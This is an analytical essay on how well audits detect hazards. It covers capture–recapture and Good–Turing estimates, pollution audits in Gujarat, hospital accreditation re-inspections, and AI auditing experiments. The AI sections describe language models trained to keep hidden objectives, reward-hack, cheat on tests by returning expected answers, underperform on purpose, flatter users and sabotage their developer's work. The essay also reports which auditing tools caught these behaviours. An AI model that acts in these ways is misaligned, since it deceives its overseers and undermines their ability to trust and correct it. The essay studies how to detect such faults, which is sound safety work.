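How much further sampling helps depends on how the 1.2% in the earlier example is divided among unseen types. If it consists of 12 types at 0.1% each, another 1,000 observations will reveal seven or eight of them and cut the chance of seeing something new to about 0.4%. If it consists of 12,000 types at one in a million each, another 1,000 observations will reveal about 12 of them and leave the chance at almost exactly 1.2%. An auditor can partly distinguish these cases, because in the second almost no rare type would appear twice.

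Some measures of coverage in automated driving don't account for unseen scenarios. They divide each parameter of a scenario, such as speed or distance, into steps and count how many combinations the developer has tested. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) cites a warning that such a grid can miss critical scenarios between its steps. The grid also leaves out any parameter that nobody chose to vary. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating scenarios automatically, concluded that none of the methods models the real world completely. It also found no objective definition of an "unknown" scenario, since people differ in what they know. The same problem arises in an audit, where night-shift workers may be familiar with a hazard that the safety department doesn't know about.

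### Comparing two lists of hazards

Many operators lack an incident record long enough for an auditor to apply Good–Turing. If two parties have searched for hazards separately, the auditor can use the overlap between their lists instead. This method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They mark and release one catch, take a second, and count how many animals in the second are already marked.

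Suppose an operator lists 40 hazards and an auditor, without seeing that list, writes down 30, 20 of which are also on the operator's list. The operator has listed two-thirds of the auditor's hazards. If it has also listed two-thirds of all the hazards, then its 40 are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60. The two lists contain 50 different hazards between them, so an estimated 10 are on neither.

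Suppose the auditor instead starts from the operator's self-assessment, as auditors usually do. The auditor again lists 30 hazards, but 28 of them are also on the operator's list. The estimated total drops to 40 × 30/28, or about 43. The two lists contain 42 different hazards, so the estimate implies that only about 1 is missing from both, although the system is no safer. If the true total is still 60, 18 hazards are on neither list, eight more than when the auditor worked independently.

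Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, described this problem in public health, where epidemiologists compare official lists to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. People whom one service refers to another will be on both services' lists. The paper calls these people "precaptured" and compares them to fish that a researcher sets aside from the first net and counts again with the second. Those fish provide no information about how many are left in the lake. A hazard that an auditor copies from the operator's list is precaptured in the same way.

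Dependence between lists can change the estimate greatly. The paper used records of 192,551 people in England with drug problems who had been in treatment, arrested for possession or put on probation. The lists were not independent, because courts and police refer people to treatment. Four statistical models of the links between the lists fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The standard procedure would have picked the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. In simulated data with a true total of 200,000, all four models could miss the truth, while a model built on the actual pattern of referrals gave 199,800. The analyst could not tell from the data alone which model was right, and had to know how people on one list came to be on another.

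The paper therefore advises researchers to record referrals and remove them before doing the calculation, and an auditor could do the same. Suppose the working papers show that the auditor found only six of the 30 hazards without help, and that four of those six are on the operator's list. The estimate is then 40 × 6/4, which is 60 again. But it now depends on so few hazards that one more match would lower it to 48. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by writing a list before opening the self-assessment.

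Even then, two people who have never communicated may have the same training and overlook the same things. If the operation in the first example had another 40 hazards that neither party would recognise, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 100. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a survey in Cambodia, describes a similar risk. Outreach workers counted homeless adolescents twice, with instructions to search beyond the places they usually visited, but they probably still tended towards the same familiar locations both times.

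A milder difference between obvious and obscure hazards also makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and each party has an 80% chance of noticing each obvious hazard and a 20% chance of noticing each obscure one. On average, each party will list 50 hazards, 34 of which appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 50/34, or about 74, and the estimated number missing from both lists is about 8. The number actually missing from both is 34, most of them obscure.

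With only two lists, the auditor cannot detect any of this from the numbers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, notes that testing whether sources depend on one another always requires at least one more source. A third list, perhaps from maintenance staff or an insurer, would help if its author had not read the other two.

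Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If an operator asks the auditor to look only for hazards missing from the operator's own list, the two lists will overlap little, and the formula will give a high estimate of the hazards missing from both. This may well be the best use of the auditor's time, but the results can't be used to estimate the total.

### Types, changing conditions and severity

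Both methods need someone to decide when two observations are of the same type. If an auditor treats every one of the 1,000 incidents as unique, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If the auditor sorts them into five broad categories, each with many incidents, the estimate is zero. In the two-list example, a strict auditor who accepts only 16 of the 20 matches gets a total of 75, and a generous one who accepts 24 gets 50. For road deaths, *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* found that the rule for matching police and hospital records affected the results much more than differences in how likely each source was to record a death. Hazards are harder to match than deaths because they have no names or dates, only the descriptions their finders chose.

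The observation also has to be open-ended. If auditors use a form with 20 named boxes and one labelled "other", hazard types seen only once will usually get lumped together under "other", and the estimate will be too low. Reading an AI model's usage records without a fixed list of categories, for instance, could turn up misbehaviour that no test was designed to find.

Both methods also require conditions to stay much the same. Good–Turing predicts the next incident only if it comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which may not be true after a major software update or a change of contractor. Capture–recapture requires a closed population, with no hazards appearing or disappearing between the two searches. *Novel Approaches for Estimating Female Sex Worker Population Size* reports that conflict in South Sudan made it impossible to keep two rounds of a survey close enough together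 to meet this condition. An operator that fixes hazards between its self-assessment and the audit also violates it.

These estimates reveal little about severity because they count every type equally, whether it causes a torn glove or an explosion. The 1.2% chance of a new type might come entirely from minor mishaps, and a catastrophic hazard that causes one incident in a million would add almost nothing to the figure. Estimating the worst outcome needs a separate calculation. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates the largest difference in a program's resource use from the differences already observed, much as researchers have extrapolated the worst answer of a language model. This method works only for harm that has already appeared in a smaller form.

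### Searching for hazards systematically

An auditor with a good estimate of how many hazards are missing still doesn't know what they are. To identify them, engineers use structured hazard analysis. One such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is common in aviation, defence and other dangerous industries. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on an AI system.

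The analyst first lists the losses that must not happen and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, teams and software, with the instructions each gives and the feedback each receives. For each instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was dangerous, gave it at the wrong moment, or stopped it too soon or too late. The last step is to work out what could cause each of these errors. For example, a control-room operator on an oil platform might close a valve too late because a gauge is slow. A search for broken parts alone can miss this error, because the valve, the gauge and the operator are all working as designed.

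Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak confidential code. Besides software faults, he found human and organisational causes, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers object. An audit that samples only the model's test results would miss this problem. Adding such hazards to the audit criteria gives auditors a chance of detecting them.

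It is less clear how much better STPA is than an ordinary discussion among experts. Mylius compared his findings with an outline of a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed the same causes. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the judgement about prevented incidents was made with hindsight.

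STPA is also limited by the hazards and the system diagram it starts from. Mylius took 18 hazards from an existing threat model and, for the demonstration, analysed one of them. If an analyst forgets a hazard at this stage, or leaves a contractor off the diagram, the later questions will uncover the omission only by luck. Mylius discusses other objections, including the effort STPA requires and its reliance on expert judgement, and answers that numerical methods can break down for unprecedented events.

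By his account, the safety frameworks of leading AI developers in September 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasting by experts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. He recommends that developers publish their method. An auditor could then repeat the analysis and compare the results, though the two analyses would not be very independent if both used the developer's diagram.

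There is little evidence about how organisations assess risk in practice, as opposed to the methods taught in textbooks. For *Risk Assessment in the Wild*, Rae and Hawkins (2012) collected real risk assessments from several fields through public searches, freedom of information requests and private requests. This let them examine assumptions about everyday practice that cannot be settled from guidance documents. But they acknowledge that their selection was arbitrary, so the collection, like a sample an auditor chooses by judgement, cannot show how common any weakness is.

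### When the risk analysis itself may be wrong

A risk analysis may end with a number, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

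Suppose the report's figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If the argument is flawed, suppose the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the analysts made a mistake.

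An error rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They suggest splitting the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its theory is adequate, that the model built from the theory is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. If these probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.6%. An unmodelled hazard makes the model inadequate, even if the theory and calculations are right.

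Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate close to zero is wrong, the true risk is probably higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For an estimated risk of 10%, correcting for possible errors hardly matters.

P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is hard to estimate because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. *Probing the Improbable* used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, as its test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) put the chance of an error in the collider's safety assessment at roughly one in 10 or one in 100. That figure is an upper bound on the risk, which is probably far lower, since most errors would not mean that the collider is dangerous. An auditor of oil platforms can make a better estimate, because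 accident rates at similar platforms give some idea of the risk when an operator's analysis is wrong.

A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the probability of catastrophe would fall from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, perhaps because both are based on the operator's list of hazards, the probability would fall only to about one in ten million.

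## Experiments in which the true faults were known

An auditor's test sensitivity can be measured only if someone knows which of the audited items really had the fault, and in an ordinary audit nobody does. Economists working in India dealt with this by having factories' pollution measured again soon after auditors had reported on it. AI researchers have instead trained language models to misbehave in particular ways, then asked auditors to work out what was wrong without being told.

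### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has three of India's five most polluted rivers. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The auditor's report goes to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

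The scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and audit prices support this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

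*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. At the treated plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

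Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a set of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were most striking for suspended particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, and had placed 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Writing down a figure slightly below the limit was probably cheaper than taking a measurement, even when an accurate figure would have made the client look better.

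Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The paper describes this gap as 29% of audits falsely reporting compliance, but the percentages are of single-pollutant readings, and each audit includes several. About 44% of readings were really over the limit. Assuming that the auditors rarely reported a compliant reading as over the limit, they passed roughly two-thirds of these violations, which gives a test sensitivity of about 0.35.

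Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same calculation for the treated plants gives a sensitivity of about 0.86. In the earlier example of 50 random checks among 1,000 systems, the higher sensitivity would raise the detection probability from about 0.30 to 0.58 with no extra visits. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of the treated plants' particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

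Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have cleaned up for the day. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the unannounced back-checks. But the treated plants had the same notice and a gap of only about five percentage points, so the auditors must have been responsible for most of the gap at the other plants.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement either, since the same people, with the same equipment and training, reported different results when the way they were chosen, paid and checked changed.

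The treatment also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

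The pollution result is less secure than the one about false reports. It depends partly on a few untreated plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. The estimate of false reporting is also imperfect, because the researchers did not choose the untreated plants for back-checks entirely at random. They wanted to include auditors who worked under both sets of rules. I still expect the true rate of false reports under the old rules to be high, given the pattern of readings and the price of an audit.

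Nobody can tell from the trial which part of the new arrangement produced the effect, because every treated plant received the whole package. The trial already included all the eligible plants in the two regions, and there were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would attract business despite the back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they would not have enough money to take the samples.

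The bonus for accuracy started only in the second year. Reported pollution at treated plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random, and something else could have changed at the start of that year.

According to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which supported the trial, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked. Duflo and colleagues believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in all markets for third-party audits. It can also arise when an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluators. The researchers caution that two years may have been too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between auditors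 and back-checkers.

### Random inspections and targeted ones

The same economists ran a second trial in Gujarat at about the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the effect of having inspectors visit more plants with less say in which ones. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the design. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received extra inspections. Each was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator's usual teams carried out the extra inspections.

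The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, although they succeeded by the usual administrative measures. The 2014 working paper of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reported that treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants at five or more times the limit, or to impose costly penalties.

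This seems to be because the regulator was already concentrating on the worst plants. When inspectors could choose, half of the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants the inspectors had decided to leave alone, and found fewer extreme violators than the targeted visits did. In simulations with a model fitted to the trial, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, but the finding that targeted visits caught more extreme violators comes from actual inspections.

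This is good real-world evidence for letting experienced inspectors choose what to inspect, at least when they are looking for serious violations of a known kind. The result is more impressive because the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. But even poor information can help an inspector who knows what the problem looks like and has visited the plants before. An inspector looking for an unmodelled hazard would have no earlier readings to go by.

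### Searching AI models for faults that researchers planted

Unlike an inspector in Gujarat, who knows which substances to measure, someone auditing an AI model may have to look for faults without knowing what kind to expect. Researchers test this skill with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a fault and another group tries to identify it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how scores are awarded to get high ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and it concerns only one fault.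 The experiment is difficult to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again, and there are few expert auditors to recruit.

AI agents can play the same game many times from a fresh start. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents built by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One investigates a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in the game from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

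That is a large improvement, but if each copy had an independent 13% chance, at least one of ten would find the answer 75% of the time. Either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step sometimes discarded a correct answer. As with repeated checks at one site, adding auditors of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a game it had not been tuned for.

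The other two agents had different tasks. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described, and its tests separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This success is unsurprising, since the agent was told which fault to test for. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to pick out the real problems. The two results measure different things, so they aren't a basis for ranking the agents.

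AuditBench is a larger and more varied test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user. Others invent citations about AI safety, favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. One of each pair was trained more strongly not to admit to it.

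The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made at most ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs in which it identified the behaviour |
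|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting the model, which the agent had to use itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with another AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversations from an automated search for misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unusual ways of prompting include having the model continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. They made no difference when the agent had to think of the prompts itself, largely because it used these methods poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When another model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers, the same kind of access became the most effective tool in the study. An auditor's formal access to a system is therefore a poor guide to what the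 audit will find. A human team with broad access but only a week to use it could easily have the same problem.

Access to a model's internals helped only in some cases. When models had weaker training against admitting their faults, five tools that used this access averaged a 46.9% success rate on models that had learned their faults from documents, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average. Adjusting models towards honesty was harmful because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

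Outside auditors may still need such access. Anthropic found that tools for examining a model's internals and search of the training data were essential to winning the game from Marks and colleagues. AuditBench's agent could not search the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another game, in which auditors who could see only a model's responses to their prompts could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The value of each kind of access evidently depends on the fault and on how well the auditor can use the evidence.

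Two of the behaviours illustrate this. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs when it also had a tool that picks out concepts active inside the model, which pointed to regulation and government. Tools of this kind didn't help with models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. Another tool had the models write the user's side of a conversation, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

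In other cases the agent had the evidence and still missed the fault. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The internal tools pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other models became increasingly excitable during a conversation. Summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery.

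The automated search for misbehaviour used a tool called Petri with its standard instructions, most of which concern opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's results, the agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the results asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents that read them followed up suspicions raised in Petri's results, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. This is direct evidence that a starting list can narrow a search, although the list came from an outside tool and the auditor was an AI agent. The same may happen to a human auditor who begins with the operator's self-assessment.

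### A blind test with sound models included

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, and the agent was told to look for one, so the score does not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. The agent was allowed ten guesses, so it could report nine faults that did not exist and still succeed. In audits of real systems, false alarms lead to wasted investigations and damage the auditors' credibility.

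*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included sound models as well as faulty ones. Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who performs the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

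He classified all five correctly. He gave each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one, and each of the other two less than a 50% chance. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sound models were also fairly difficult to clear, because they behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic had released.

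The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations but left those flags out of its overall summary. The average scores also hid the sabotage, because they combined a few clear cases with thousands of conversations that had milder problems. The human auditor found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit report that gives only averages can therefore mislead readers about a rare but serious fault, even when the sample contains proof of it.

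Treutlein and colleagues note limits to this result. They trained the saboteurs to do harm, but did not train them to conceal it or evade the audit. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. The auditor knew that any fault would be sabotage of the company, so he had to find examples of a known problem, which is easier than working out what the problem is.

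### What honesty and planted faults leave untested

The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and by the same methods. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it meant that a plant discharging an unlisted poison could have passed both the audit and the back-check. The sensitivity of 0.86 applies only to listed pollutants. The trial measured whether auditors would take and report readings that they already knew how to take.

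In the AI experiments, the auditors had no client who would have preferred a clean report, so the difficulty was finding the fault. A real audit can miss faults and also fail to report some of those it finds. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of unnamed faults, as the agent did with the best tool in AuditBench. If the auditor reports only 35% of those, as with violations under Gujarat's old rules, about 20% of all the faults will reach the regulator. At the 86% reported under the new rules, about half will. These figures come from very different settings and only illustrate why neither a better search nor a more honest report is enough alone.

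Another limitation is that researchers can only plant faults that someone has thought of, however carefully they design the experiment. Most of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench are familiar worries in AI research, such as flattery, hidden loyalties and cheating on tests, so an AI agent or a human expert looking for faults will probably think of them too. A high detection rate for such faults is therefore only weak evidence that auditors would find a fault that neither they nor the people planting faults had thought of.

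The scoring adds to this problem. Llama 3.3 had some undesirable behaviours before retraining, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. If the agent reports one of these but misses the planted behaviour, the run counts as a failure. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but it gives no credit for finding a genuine fault that nobody had anticipated, which is the discovery that would matter most in a real audit.

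Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training a model on a single narrow behaviour tends to leave a small, recognisable trace in its internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse. But the AuditBench models were specifically trained not to admit their behaviour, and many models with natural faults will not have had this training.

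An auditor could try to estimate the number of natural faults by capture–recapture, with the planted faults as the marked animals. If the auditor finds half of the planted faults and ten natural ones, the estimate is 20 natural faults. This assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find. In AuditBench, the easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training, but the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Finding ten natural faults would imply a total of about 20 at the first rate and 45 at the second. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, so an auditor would have no good reason to prefer either estimate.

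## Repeat inspections and measurements of systems in use

Outside an experiment, nobody knows where all the faults are, but a second inspector can visit soon after the first and record what the first missed. The US government has done this with hospitals for decades. Records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, also show how patients fare while inspectors are in the building.

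A hospital that wants payment from Medicare must meet federal conditions on matters such as patients' rights, infection control and fire safety. It can have a state agency inspect it, or it can pay a private accreditor whose standards the government has approved. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. According to its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of Medicare hospitals qualified through an accreditor in fiscal year 2021. The largest accreditor, The Joint Commission, covered more than 2,900 of them.

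Hospital accreditation lasts up to three years, and the accreditor must inspect the hospital again before the accreditation expires. Every accredited hospital therefore gets a visit, whereas the American offshore rule requires auditors to visit only 15% of an operator's facilities. There is no risk of leaving a dangerous hospital out of the sample, but inspectors still see only some of each hospital's records and shifts.

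### How the second inspection worked

Each year CMS chose some of the hospitals that accreditors were about to inspect. Within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, a team from the state agency carried out a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked only at the serious deficiencies in the state's report and checked whether the accreditor had recorded anything comparable. A deficiency was serious if it was bad enough to limit the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or to endanger patients.

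CMS calls the sample representative, but the choice of hospitals also depended on accreditors' monthly schedules, the accuracy of those schedules, targets for each state, and budgets. The 99 hospitals re-inspected in fiscal 2019 were only 3% of the 3,332 accredited hospitals, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). That sample is large enough to estimate how well accreditors do their job, but too small to find most of the deficiencies they miss.

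Fiscal 2019 was the last full year of these re-inspections. CMS suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, carried out none in fiscal 2021, and has since decided to replace them.

### What the accreditors had missed

State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 48 of the 99 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed at least one of these deficiencies in 42 of the 48. CMS divides 42 by 99 and reports a "disparity rate" of 42%. In the five months of fiscal 2020 before the suspension, the rate was 45% (18 of 40 hospitals).

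The disparity rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes hospitals where the state found nothing serious, so the accreditor had nothing to miss. Of the 99 hospitals, 57 had no disparity, but at 51 of those the state had found nothing serious. Accreditors had matched every serious finding at only the remaining six. This also makes it hard to compare different kinds of facility, as the results for fiscal 2019 show.

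| Type of facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor had missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

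Accreditors of home health agencies missed at least one serious deficiency at seven of the eight agencies where the state found any, the same proportion as for hospitals. Their disparity rate is far lower than that of hospital accreditors mainly because the state found so few deficiencies. Medicare's condition on building safety, which hospitals fail more often than any other, does not apply to these agencies because they treat people in their own homes.

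CMS counts a survey as a miss if the accreditor overlooked even one of the state's serious findings, so its figures do not mean that accreditors overlook seven-eighths of all serious deficiencies. If a hospital has three serious deficiencies and an accreditor has an even chance of noticing each, it will notice all three only one time in eight, and CMS will record a miss the other seven times. In early 2020 The Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100% for psychiatric hospitals, although it had matched some of the state's findings at all five hospitals the state re-inspected.

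The results are more moderate for individual deficiencies. In fiscal 2019 the state inspectors cited hospitals 17 times for infection control, and accreditors had missed 11 of these deficiencies. They had also missed 10 of 16 for patients' rights and 7 of 13 for the hospital's governing body. In total, accreditors missed 28 of 46, a sensitivity of about 0.4. The figures for buildings are harder to interpret. CMS reports 24 misses among 53 citations in one place and 24 misses among 31 hospitals in another, so the sensitivity could be 0.55 or 0.23, depending on whether one counts citations or hospitals.

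CMS is more lenient about severity ratings, and credits an accreditor with a comparable finding even if the accreditor classed the deficiency as minor. A miss therefore means that the accreditor recorded nothing comparable. CMS has separately found that accreditors put some problems in a lower category than the descriptions in their own reports warranted, much as offshore auditors may have called some deficiencies "opportunities for improvement".

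### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two teams visited at different times, and the hospital may have changed in between. Accreditors and hospitals raised this objection repeatedly when CMS asked for comments on its rules. The objection matters more for some figures than for others.

Suppose a hospital has ten serious deficiencies. The accreditor finds five, and the hospital repairs four of them before the state arrives. The state finds the remaining six, five of which the accreditor had missed. The accreditor therefore appears to have missed 83% of the deficiencies, when it missed only half. Prompt repairs make an accreditor's sensitivity seem lower than it is, so my figure of 0.4 for the three conditions may be too low. The disparity rate is less vulnerable to this bias, because repairing a deficiency that the accreditor had found cannot create a new miss.

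However, deficiencies that arise between the two inspections could inflate the disparity rate. Staff may wash their hands less carefully once the accreditor has gone, and the state would find a lapse that didn't exist, or at least wasn't visible, a few weeks earlier. This is a reasonable explanation for missed infection control problems. It is less convincing for building problems, such as a missing fire barrier, which seldom develop within eight weeks.

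The evidence is also most extensive for fire safety. Across the 139 hospital re-inspections of fiscal 2019 and early 2020, state inspectors recorded 165 problems with sprinklers, and accreditors had missed 53 of them, or 32%. CMS reports this as 5.5% because it divides the misses by all 960 fire-safety citations, not just those for sprinklers. The share missed rose from about 18% in fiscal 2019 to 51% in early 2020. A few hospitals with many faulty sprinklers may account for much of that rise, so it isn't good evidence that accreditors got worse.

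Small samples make the disparity rate less precise, and can make it either too high or too low. CMS says only that a small sample may produce a higher rate, and gives the example of an accreditor that misses deficiencies at 12 of 77 facilities (16%) and then at 12 of 38 (32%). This example assumes that halving the sample leaves the number of misses unchanged, but one would expect about six misses and the same rate as before. With 99 hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the disparity rate runs from about 33% to 52%, so the rise to 45% in early 2020 is weak evidence of a real change.

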